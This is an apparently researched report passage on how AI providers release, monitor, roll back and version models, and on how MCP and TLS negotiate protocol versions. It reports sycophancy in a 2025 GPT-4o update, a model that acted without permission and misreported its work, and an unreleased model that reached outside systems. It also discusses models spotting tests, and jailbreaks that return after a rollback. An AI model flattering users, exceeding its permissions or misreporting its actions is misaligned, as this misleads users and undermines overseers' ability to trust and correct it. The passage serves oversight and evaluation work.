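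Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested only small models: a network with two small convolutional layers that recognises handwritten digits, the last layer of the image classifier ResNet18, and single layers that sort text using the outputs of larger language models, whose own weights were not updated. The calculated ranges become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. The guarantee also restricts learning. In one digit experiment, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the software had a small sample of that task in advance and could use it to choose which weights to leave free.

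The text experiments used single layers, which resemble the probes some providers use as safety classifiers, so probes seem a more realistic first use of the method than chat models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering version of GPT-4o combined the new reward signal from users' ratings with better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI later concluded that each change may have pushed the model towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

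OpenAI's GPT-4o update passed its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and its A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against a few testers' doubts, and it chose to release the update.

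OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

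Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the lack of a sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. But more testing of the same kind would not have helped much. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and usage patterns. The new training also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to please its raters was likely to do well on the test. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model flattering ordinary ones.

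### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer an optional early trial to users willing to give feedback, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be minor.

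OpenAI had introduced the sycophancy tests by August 2025. On the offline test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the early A/B tests on live traffic are more convincing. In those tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users compared with the latest GPT-4o.

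OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company now takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write its own. Automated graders then look for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. The company developed the method on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from users who allow such use. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across all the releases it studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also ran it on recent GPT-5.4 conversations.

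Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of conversations simulated this way as tests, against 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional test sets. The method might have caught the flattery in 2025, but only if a grader had recognised flattery as a fault. The replayed conversations also come from people using the old model, and they may use the new one differently.

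OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite some regressions, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after finding, according to Mint, that the model sometimes carried on without permission and misreported what it had done. The company has also begun to intervene earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests.

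### Why a staged release misses rare harms

In a staged release, the provider sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases that share if the measurements stay acceptable. Engineers call the first stage a canary. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand what will end the trial and who has the authority to stop it. Limiting traffic may be enough for a program that only summarises documents, but for an agent that can act, the provider can also restrict its tools, data, number of tool calls and running time.

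Suppose a failure occurs with probability *p* in each interaction, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* interactions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the provider needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A one-in-100,000 failure therefore takes about 300,000 interactions. The table applies this to a hypothetical service with 10 million interactions a day that gives the new version 1% of them.

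| Failure rate | Interactions needed | Length of the 1% stage | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 1 |

These figures assume that someone recognises every failure. If monitoring catches only one in ten failures, each stage has to last ten times as long. A single failure also doesn't show that the update made things worse, since the old version may have failed just as often. If the old failure rate was one in 100,000 interactions and the new version doubles it, the provider needs about a million interactions to have a better than 80% chance of detecting the increase, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

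A provider who weighs the consequences of a wrong decision may want still more evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who initially thinks a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who counts releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than a needless delay. This regulator would need 915 tests without a failure for a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000. Both figures are roughly three times what the 3/*p* rule gives.

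Replaying old conversations lets a provider collect more cases without exposing users, but OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to extrapolate from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses problems such as predicting from 100 failed jailbreaks whether any of 10,000 similar ones will succeed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) aims to limit the chance of meeting a type of failure that no test has shown, drawing on a method that biologists use to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. If 10,000 tests reveal five types of failure that each occurred only once, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is roughly 5 in 10,000. Both approaches depend on the tests resembling real use.

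The way people use a model also changes during a staged release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that engineers designed staged releases for ordinary software, and few people have studied how well they work for models whose inputs are shifting. If many more students use a chatbot during exam season, a developer who compares this week's new version with last week's old one could mistake a change in users for a change in the model. Running both versions at the same time on randomly divided traffic avoids that error.

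GPT-4o often flattered users, so even a small trial produced plenty of examples. The trial failed to catch the problem because nobody was measuring flattery, and a longer trial would have failed for the same reason.

### Checks before release compared with rollback after it

A provider can focus on stopping bad updates before release or on reversing them quickly afterwards. Qin, Luan and colleagues compared these approaches in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), using a simulated two-armed robot that kept retraining its skills. In each of four runs, they sabotaged three of the updates by adding random noise to the weights. One version of the system tested each update against the current skills on 30 trial episodes and rejected it if its average reward was more than 10% lower. Another version accepted every update, then restored the previous skills if performance fell more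 than 15% below its recent level.

The check before release rejected all 12 sabotaged updates. Rollback caught all three sabotaged updates in three runs and none in the fourth, where performance never dropped by the 15% needed to trigger it.

The perfect score is less impressive because Qin and colleagues chose enough noise to push the sabotaged updates well past the 10% limit. The check also rejected 22.5% of the updates they had not sabotaged, ranging from none in two of the runs to half in another. Some of these may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also cause regressions. Regardless of the amount of noise, the check had the advantage that it could reject a bad update without the robot first having to work with it.

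What the check measures matters as much as when it runs. A safety layer on the same robot removed 98–100% of rule violations on five of six tasks, largely by cancelling the robot's movements, and the robot completed none of the tasks. Qin and colleagues at first scored the layer only on violations, so it looked nearly perfect. A safety update to a chatbot could pass a check that counts only violations by making the chatbot refuse every request.

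Rollback can fail even when the system detects the problem in time. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgraded robot skill that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check before each grasp. Every movement stays within the safety limits and the robot succeeds more often, but the rollback procedure relies on the skipped check. The paper's system therefore tests, before releasing a new version, whether it could still recover if that version failed. With this test, 79.6% of rollbacks restored a safe, working state, compared with 58.3% without it.

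Qin and colleagues calculated the second figure from the logs of the full system rather than by running that version separately. When they reran two other reduced versions, the results came within two percentage points of the calculated ones. Both studies used simulated robots with a numerical measure of success, which a chatbot giving personal advice doesn't have. The 21-point difference therefore supports testing recoverability separately, but it is weaker evidence of how much such a test would help a chatbot.

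### When the old version no longer fits

Rolling back can also reopen an old vulnerability. Suppose version 8 of a model resists a jailbreak that worked on version 7, but also encourages some users to stop taking their medication. Restoring version 7 protects those users but brings back the jailbreak, which attackers may know about by then. The provider could restore version 7 and train a classifier to catch the jailbreak, or keep version 8 and restrict medical conversations while it retrains the model. The better choice depends on how often each failure occurs, how much harm it does and how well the temporary protection works. Chip makers often prevent old vulnerabilities from returning by designing hardware to reject old firmware, but model providers usually want to be able to roll back.

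After a rollback, the current classifiers may not work with the old model. A probe trained on version 8's internal activity can give meaningless scores on version 7. The provider can restore version 7's probes, but those will not have been trained on attacks discovered since. To keep version 7 ready for use, the provider has to continue retraining its probes after version 8 replaces it. Classifiers that use only text are easier to carry over, though their thresholds may need adjusting.

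A rollback also doesn't repair stored memory, a problem Qiu raised. If a sycophantic model saves a note that a user's business plan is brilliant, the restored model will read that note in later conversations. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. Abbas and colleagues favour keeping recent facts and preferences outside the weights, where an operator can correct or delete a single item, and recording where each item came from. If that record includes the model version, the provider can find the notes that the faulty version wrote. The provider can't take back an email or a payment so easily, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends logging both the rollback and any actions taken to make up for the damage.

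Before releasing version 8, a provider can check for most of these problems by running version 7 with the new classifiers and a copy of the memory that version 8 wrote in testing. If version 7 fails, the provider can't rely on a rollback and can prepare another response, such as switching off the affected feature.

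## Version: what a model name does and does not fix

In practice, a model's name fixes the weights at most. The provider can change the classifiers, instructions and routing around them without changing the name. But restoring version 7 of a model works only if "version 7" still refers to the same system. Customers who pin a model also assume that its name does, as do regulators who rely on a safety report months after its publication.

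### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a fixed set of weights, while an alias can move from one snapshot to another. A silent update is a change to deployed behaviour that the provider has not publicly linked to a named version and a date. These definitions are easy to apply when a developer trains new weights, gives them a new name and publishes release notes, but many updates do not follow this pattern.

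A provider can replace a safety classifier without changing the weights. The snapshot stays the same, because the definition covers only weights, but users may get refusals where they used to get answers. Whether the update is silent depends on what the provider publishes. Anthropic's new biology classifier for Fable 5 was not a silent update, because the company's announcement named the model and gave the date, 6 August 2026.

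Numerical precision is harder to classify. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number. A host can round the weights to eight or four bits, a process called quantization, to reduce the memory the model needs. For a model with 120 billion weights, going from 16 bits to four reduces the memory they take up from 240 gigabytes to 60. But a four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so rounding slightly changes most of the weights, which changes some of the answers. Strictly, the rounded model is a different snapshot, so Abraham and Bucknall count quantization as a change to the model, but a host can still sell it under the original name. Of the seven hosts in their study, only Together AI discloses the precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision.

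New weights under an old name are normal if the name is an alias. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024 and updated it through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A company that used that name in its program in 2024 would have received a new model about every two months without changing its code. DeepSeek recorded the changes in public release notes, so they were not silent updates, but a customer who didn't read the notes would have had no warning. Replacing the weights behind a snapshot's name would break the provider's promise to keep them fixed, even if the provider announced the change.

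A bug fix can change a model's results without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 25 September 2026 the company fixed an image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI published and dated the update but kept the models' names, so customers who thought they had pinned one of the models still got different results.

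### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

The three companies use similar-looking names for quite different promises. The Google entries come from its documentation for Gemini 3.5 and earlier models.

| Name | Type | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Snapshot | Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Alias | Points to the most recent dated snapshot |
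| gpt-6-astra | Snapshot | Performance and behaviour stay consistent |
| chat-latest | Alias | Points to a recent ChatGPT model, with regular updates |
| gemini-3.5-flash | Stable version | "Usually" does not change |
| gemini-flash-latest | Alias | Moves with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email |

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives the most precise account of what stays fixed. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, every model identifier has referred to a single snapshot, and an updated model gets a new identifier. Older models have a full identifier with a date and a shorter alias without one. An alias such as claude-sonnet-4-5 can be switched to a different snapshot, unlike the identifier claude-sonnet-4-6. Anthropic does not promise to keep the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which turns the model's probabilities into words, the same under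 an identifier, so customers have no guarantee that refusals will stay stable. It tells customers who notice unexpected differences that a change to this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

OpenAI makes a broader promise about behaviour but gives customers less to pin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, gpt-6-astra, with no dated alternative. Customers have to trust that OpenAI will not point that name at a different model, and the September fix to Sol and Luna shows that behaviour under such a name can change. OpenAI also uses "snapshot" loosely, applying it to chat-latest, which it pointed at newer ChatGPT models in June, August and October.

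Google does not say what would make a stable model change. On Google Cloud, some models no longer have separate names for the alias and the snapshot. Google lists gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, so a customer could pin the numbered version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the alias and the stable version are both named gemini-2.5-pro, so a customer cannot choose between them.

### One name with two sets of safeguards

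One model name can also have different safeguards on different platforms on the same day. When Anthropic launched the August biology classifier on its own services, it listed Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as "to follow", and a version of the notice that refers to September still listed them that way. AWS's *Available models* states that Claude Platform on AWS uses the same model identifiers as Anthropic's API. Until the update reached that platform, two programs could send the same question about a blood test to the same model name, and one could get an answer while the other got a refusal.

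This is a weaker guarantee than Anthropic once appeared to give. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic described snapshots with the same date as identical on every platform. That may have been true of the weights, but a model's behaviour also depends on the classifiers in front of them.

Filters that a host adds, like Microsoft's on Azure OpenAI, can also make the same model respond differently on different services. A jailbreak that works on OpenAI's service may fail on Azure, and Azure may block a harmless question that OpenAI's service answers. A safety test on one service therefore doesn't establish how the model behaves on another.

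### What fallbacks did to Fable 5's scores

Fable 5 shows how much these surrounding parts can affect a measurement. When independent testers evaluated it in June 2026, its classifiers refused some questions or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8, so the testers had to decide whether to count Opus's answers towards Fable's score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results.

The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable, one in which Opus answered the questions Fable refused and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, Fable scored 75.14% with Opus's answers and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% (second place) with Opus's answers and 55.56% (94th place) without them. If both GPQA scores come from the same run, Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers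 credited to Fable in the higher one.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, ranked Fable first on its Intelligence Index with a blended score of 64.9. About 8% of the tasks went to Opus, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks, sometimes partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable completed alone, and 22.0% when the evaluators included those that Opus had worked on. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

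Both ways of scoring are defensible. The blended score estimates what a customer with fallback receives, and counting refusals as failures estimates what a program without fallback receives. Neither measures the ability of Fable's weights alone, and both go out of date when Anthropic changes the safeguards. Anthropic made the July and August classifier updates and the switch to Opus 5 for flagged biology questions without changing the name Fable 5. Readers can't compare a GPQA score from June with one from September unless the testers report the date, the service and the fallback setting.

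### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much of this outsiders can follow from public information. Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement, reproducibility, outside monitoring, differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and the link between safety evaluations and deployed models. They applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They assessed the seven hosts with four separate questions.

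One rater did all the scoring, using documentation and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a passage for each score, for more than 270 entries in total. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies again, so the study has no measure of how often two raters would agree. Much of the evidence dates from May 2026, before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-6.

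The nine providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI because the scorecard skipped two questions for Cohere, which had no comparable chatbot. The individual answers are more informative than the totals, which combine things as different as retirement notices and the ability to reproduce an answer.

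| What the company publishes or provides | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety changes | 2 of 9 |
| The name of the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
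| A way to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Most providers publish serious safety evaluations, but outsiders can't connect the results to the system they are using. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports safety scores for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Customers could call gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't link its scores to dated snapshots. OpenAI's usage policy covers its whole service, so it doesn't identify the rules that applied to the evaluated model. An auditor who got worse results from the API could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model, tested a different snapshot or used different safeguards.

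Anthropic is the only provider that names the evaluated snapshot. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. However, some of the card's results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the model that customers call.

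The score of zero for verification depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. If matching a name in the API to the same name in a safety report is enough, Anthropic arguably qualifies. But Abraham and Bucknall require evidence that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones the company tested. The API returns a model name, but the provider supplies it and the customer has to take it on trust.

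Chatbots are even harder to trace. None of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. Six of the hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. These scores measure disclosure, so a company could keep excellent internal records and still score badly. But customers and regulators can't see those records, so Abraham and Bucknall propose specific triggers for disclosing changes.

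### Detecting changes from outside

An outsider can look for changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. This is useful even if the provider is honest, because the provider may not know that anything has changed. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic affected as many as 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

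The comparison has to be statistical, because a model's output is partly random. Even the probabilities it assigns to words vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing. Repeating a benchmark averages out this variation but is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by examining probabilities instead of answers. Their software sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. It collects a sample of these values on two occasions. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the earlier and later samples, and *m* is the number of tokens, the difference is

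*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

To test whether *S* could be due to chance, the software pools the two samples, splits them at random many times and counts how often a split produces a difference at least as large. If that almost never happens, the service has probably changed.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints (each one model at one host) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. The 2026 method needs only the output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, where the model chooses the most likely token, most prompts give the same token every time, but a border input gives different tokens on different runs. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and then only one of the tokens appears. To find border inputs, the software sends random one-token prompts three times each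 and keeps those that produce different answers.

In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample but not the other. Suppose *k* tokens are tied, and the tester takes *a* samples at the start and *b* samples later. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)ᵃ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)ᵇ

If a change has broken the tie in favour of one token, the probability of missing it is at most (1/*k*)ᵃ. With two tied tokens, 50 samples at the start and three later, a miss is almost impossible, but the false-alarm rate is 25% because three draws often give the same token by chance. Ten later samples would reduce this rate to 0.2%. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues took three later samples for each of five prompts and averaged the changes in how often each token appeared, so they could set an alarm threshold.

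The table compares the methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. Accuracy is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |
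| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The border-input figures come from a later test on nine models instead of five, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. In that test, the best competing method that used only output cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Both of the cheap methods could often detect a single step of further training.

Hourly monitoring needs a much lower false-alarm rate than an occasional test. A rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year on each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues therefore raised an alarm only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. None was on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. All but three involved open models, although most of the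 endpoints served them.

No independent record was available to check these alarms against. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The border-input study found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, and Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company started redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model, even though the requested name included a version number.

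For an open model, a customer can also compare the service with an authentic copy run on the customer's own machine. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, designed to avoid recognisable query patterns because a dishonest host that spotted the test could answer it with the authentic model. Nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can make this comparison.

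Some newer services block the cheap methods. GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or let customers set the temperature, according to OpenAI, so neither method works on it as designed. Border inputs also failed on two models on Amazon Bedrock because the service hid the reasoning that came before the answer.

Both methods would miss most classifier updates, which is a more serious limitation for safety. A new biology classifier would not normally flag the letter "x", so the model's first token would stay the same. To notice the update, a tester needs questions close to the line between permitted and prohibited. If the service went from refusing 50% of these questions to 20%, asking about 40 before the update and 40 after it would usually be enough to detect the change. But a provider may suspend an account that keeps sending borderline questions about pathogens, and a refusal rate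 alone doesn't show whether the classifier, the system prompt or the weights changed.

Contracts can also discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarks, but only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit certain competing uses, and a company could interpret those clauses to cover benchmarks. Anthropic used such a clause to cut off a competitor, OpenAI, from Claude in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. It is less clear that these clauses would stop a bank from checking its own support assistant. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing for research and auditing, which would remove the doubt.

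### Content hashes

Providers could save outsiders much of this work by publishing better identifiers. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short string computed from the deployed files. Changing a single bit in the files changes the hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Replicate keeps old versions available under their hashes, so an evaluator can publish the hash with the test results and anyone can request that version later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their study.

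A hash covers only the files it was computed from. If the host puts a new filter in front of the model, or a customer's application adds a different system prompt, the behaviour can change while the hash stays the same. A provider could publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, each classifier with its threshold, and the routing rules. Customers would then see which part had changed and when, without the provider having to reveal the prompt's text or the classifier's details. They would still need tests to find out whether the change had made the system safer.

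An evaluator who relies on hashes also has to trust the host. Nobody can compute a hash of the weights from the model's answers, so the evaluator can verify only that Replicate reports the same hash. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator can use Replicate's hashes to verify that the served files are identical to the evaluated ones, but a dishonest or misconfigured host could report one version and run another. Ruling that out requires evidence from the machine that ran the model, such as a statement signed by its hardware.

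## Version negotiation: how old and new components agree on rules

An identifier shows which version of a component is running, but old and new components also need a way to work together. Some safety mechanisms work only if both sides of a connection take part. Suppose a company updates its payment tool to ask for the user's confirmation before sending money. The tool has no screen, so it passes the question to the chat application, which has to display it and return the answer. An application written before the update can't do that.

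Version negotiation is the exchange in which two programs agree on which version of a protocol (the rules for their messages) and which optional features to use. They need it because different companies usually own the two programs and update them at different times, so for months or years some programs have the new rules and others don't.

### How MCP programs agree on a version

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The application contains an MCP client, which sends requests to an MCP server. The server offers tools, such as a search of a company's files, and runs them on request. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, developers download the main MCP software libraries almost 500 million times a month.

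The Model Context Protocol project names each version after the date of the last change that broke compatibility with older software. The current version is 2026-07-28. The protocol's versioning page explains that compatible changes don't alter the date, so two programs that both report 2026-07-28 can still differ in small ways.

Until July 2026, an MCP connection began with a handshake. The client proposed a protocol version, the server accepted it or offered another, and the agreed version applied to the whole session. The July revision removed the handshake and the session. Every request now includes the protocol version, the client's identity and the optional features the client supports, so any of a service's machines can handle it without a record of earlier requests.

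If a server supports the version stated in a request, it carries out the request. If it doesn't, it must return an error that lists the versions it supports. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* gives the example of a client that asks for a nonexistent version, 1900-01-01, and receives an error listing 2026-07-28 and 2025-11-25. The client should then try again with a listed version that it also supports, or tell the user if there isn't one. A client can also get the list in advance by sending a discovery request, which every server must answer.

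Optional features, called extensions, work similarly. Each side lists the ones it supports. If only one side supports an extension, that side must either carry on with the core protocol or reject the request. The rules recommend, but don't require, that the extension's documentation explain what happens in this case. The same rule covers extensions that can be dropped harmlessly, such as a progress display, and safety features, where carrying on without the extension removes the protection.

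The July revision also changed how a server asks the user a question. Servers used to send questions over a connection that stayed open. Now the server replies to the client's request with "input required" and its questions, and the client resends the request with the user's answers. The database company Supabase plans to use this to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

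### Old clients and new servers

The July revision changed how a connection opens, so programs that support only earlier versions can't communicate with programs that support only the new one. Developers can write programs that support both. The table shows which rules apply in each combination, where "old" means versions up to November 2025 and "new" means July 2026 onwards.

| | Old-only server | Server with both | New-only server |
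|---|---|---|---|
| **Old-only client** | Old rules | Old rules | Fails |
| **Client with both** | Old rules | New rules | New rules |
| **New-only client** | Fails | New rules | New rules |

When a client that supports only the new version calls a server that supports only the old one, the client may get an error or no reply. If the request makes sense in both formats, the server may carry it out under the old rules. MCP's rules therefore recommend that clients on local connections send the discovery request first, so that the failure is predictable.

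A client that supports only the old handshake can't recover from a new-only server's error. It can't produce a request in the new format, even if the error names the version it needs. A server that supports both formats can't move the client to the new version either. *Protocol versions*, part of the documentation for MCP's PHP library, explains that if a server offered the new version through the old handshake, the two programs would end up with a connection that neither could use, so somebody has to update the client. GitLab's *MCP Server*, an issue report about an earlier version of the protocol, records a similar problem. Clients such as the coding assistant Continue couldn't connect because GitLab's server supported only the June 2025 version, and their developers had to update them.

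In three of the nine combinations, the programs work together under the old rules, and users may not notice that they lack the new protections. For example, the July revision requires a client to check which login service issued an authorisation code before using it. The check stops an attacker from making the client confuse two services. An old client without this check can still connect to a server that supports both formats.

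Most developers leave the choice of version to a library. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the official Python library sends a discovery request by default and switches to the old handshake if the server returns an error. Some libraries let developers prevent this switch. In the TypeScript library, the client never uses the old handshake if the developer removes the old versions from its list, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The Ruby library has a mode that requires the new format.

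The new format has no channel for a server to contact the user unprompted, so the Python documentation recommends the old handshake for programs that need one. A developer whose confirmation prompts use such a channel has to rewrite them before moving to the new version.

### Withdrawing old features

At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, large companies that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". MCP's deprecation policy, written in response, keeps a deprecated feature in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that first marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this period to as little as 90 days if the feature poses an active security risk. A risk qualifies if either someone has published a security advisory about the feature or attackers are known to be exploiting it, and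 if no available fix would keep the feature in place.

Ninety days is much longer than the 16 hours Sangfor needs to retrain a classifier. The longer period gives developers time to rewrite their programs, but until the feature is removed, each operator has to decide whether to switch it off.

The July revision deprecated several features, including sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model. The maintainers can't normally remove sampling before 28 July 2027. The API company Zuplo points out that the same revision deleted the old handshake without a deprecation period, and that no feature has yet gone through the whole deprecation process.

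A model provider can retire a model by shutting down its servers, but nobody runs MCP centrally, so two programs that both support a feature can keep using it after it is deleted from the specification. Developers may also miss the warning that comes before a removal. The official libraries must mark deprecated features, but a developer who seldom updates a library could skip from a release before the warning to one after the removal. Developers who don't use an official library get no warning unless they read the changelog.

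### How TLS stops forced downgrades

In a downgrade, two programs settle on an older, weaker version than the best one they both support. This can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause it. Much of what engineers know about preventing downgrades comes from Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A browser opens a TLS connection by listing the versions and encryption methods it supports, and the server chooses from the list. The browser sends this list before encryption starts, so an attacker on the network can delete the strong options from it. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) cites the Logjam attack, which forced browsers and servers to use a deliberately weakened method left over from old US export rules. The attacker could then break the encryption while the connection was in progress.

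TLS checks for this kind of tampering at the end of the negotiation. Each side uses the new shared key to compute a code from all the messages it has sent and received. If an attacker has changed the list, the codes don't match and the connection ends. But an attacker who has already broken a weak key can forge the code. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, therefore includes an extra check, which Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out:

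1. The browser offers TLS 1.3 and 1.2, and the attacker deletes 1.3 from the list.
2. The server supports 1.3 but sees only 1.2 on offer. It chooses 1.2 and ends the random number in its reply with a fixed eight-byte marker, which spells "DOWNGRD" followed by the number 1.
3. The server signs the random number with its permanent key, so the attacker can't remove the marker without invalidating the signature.
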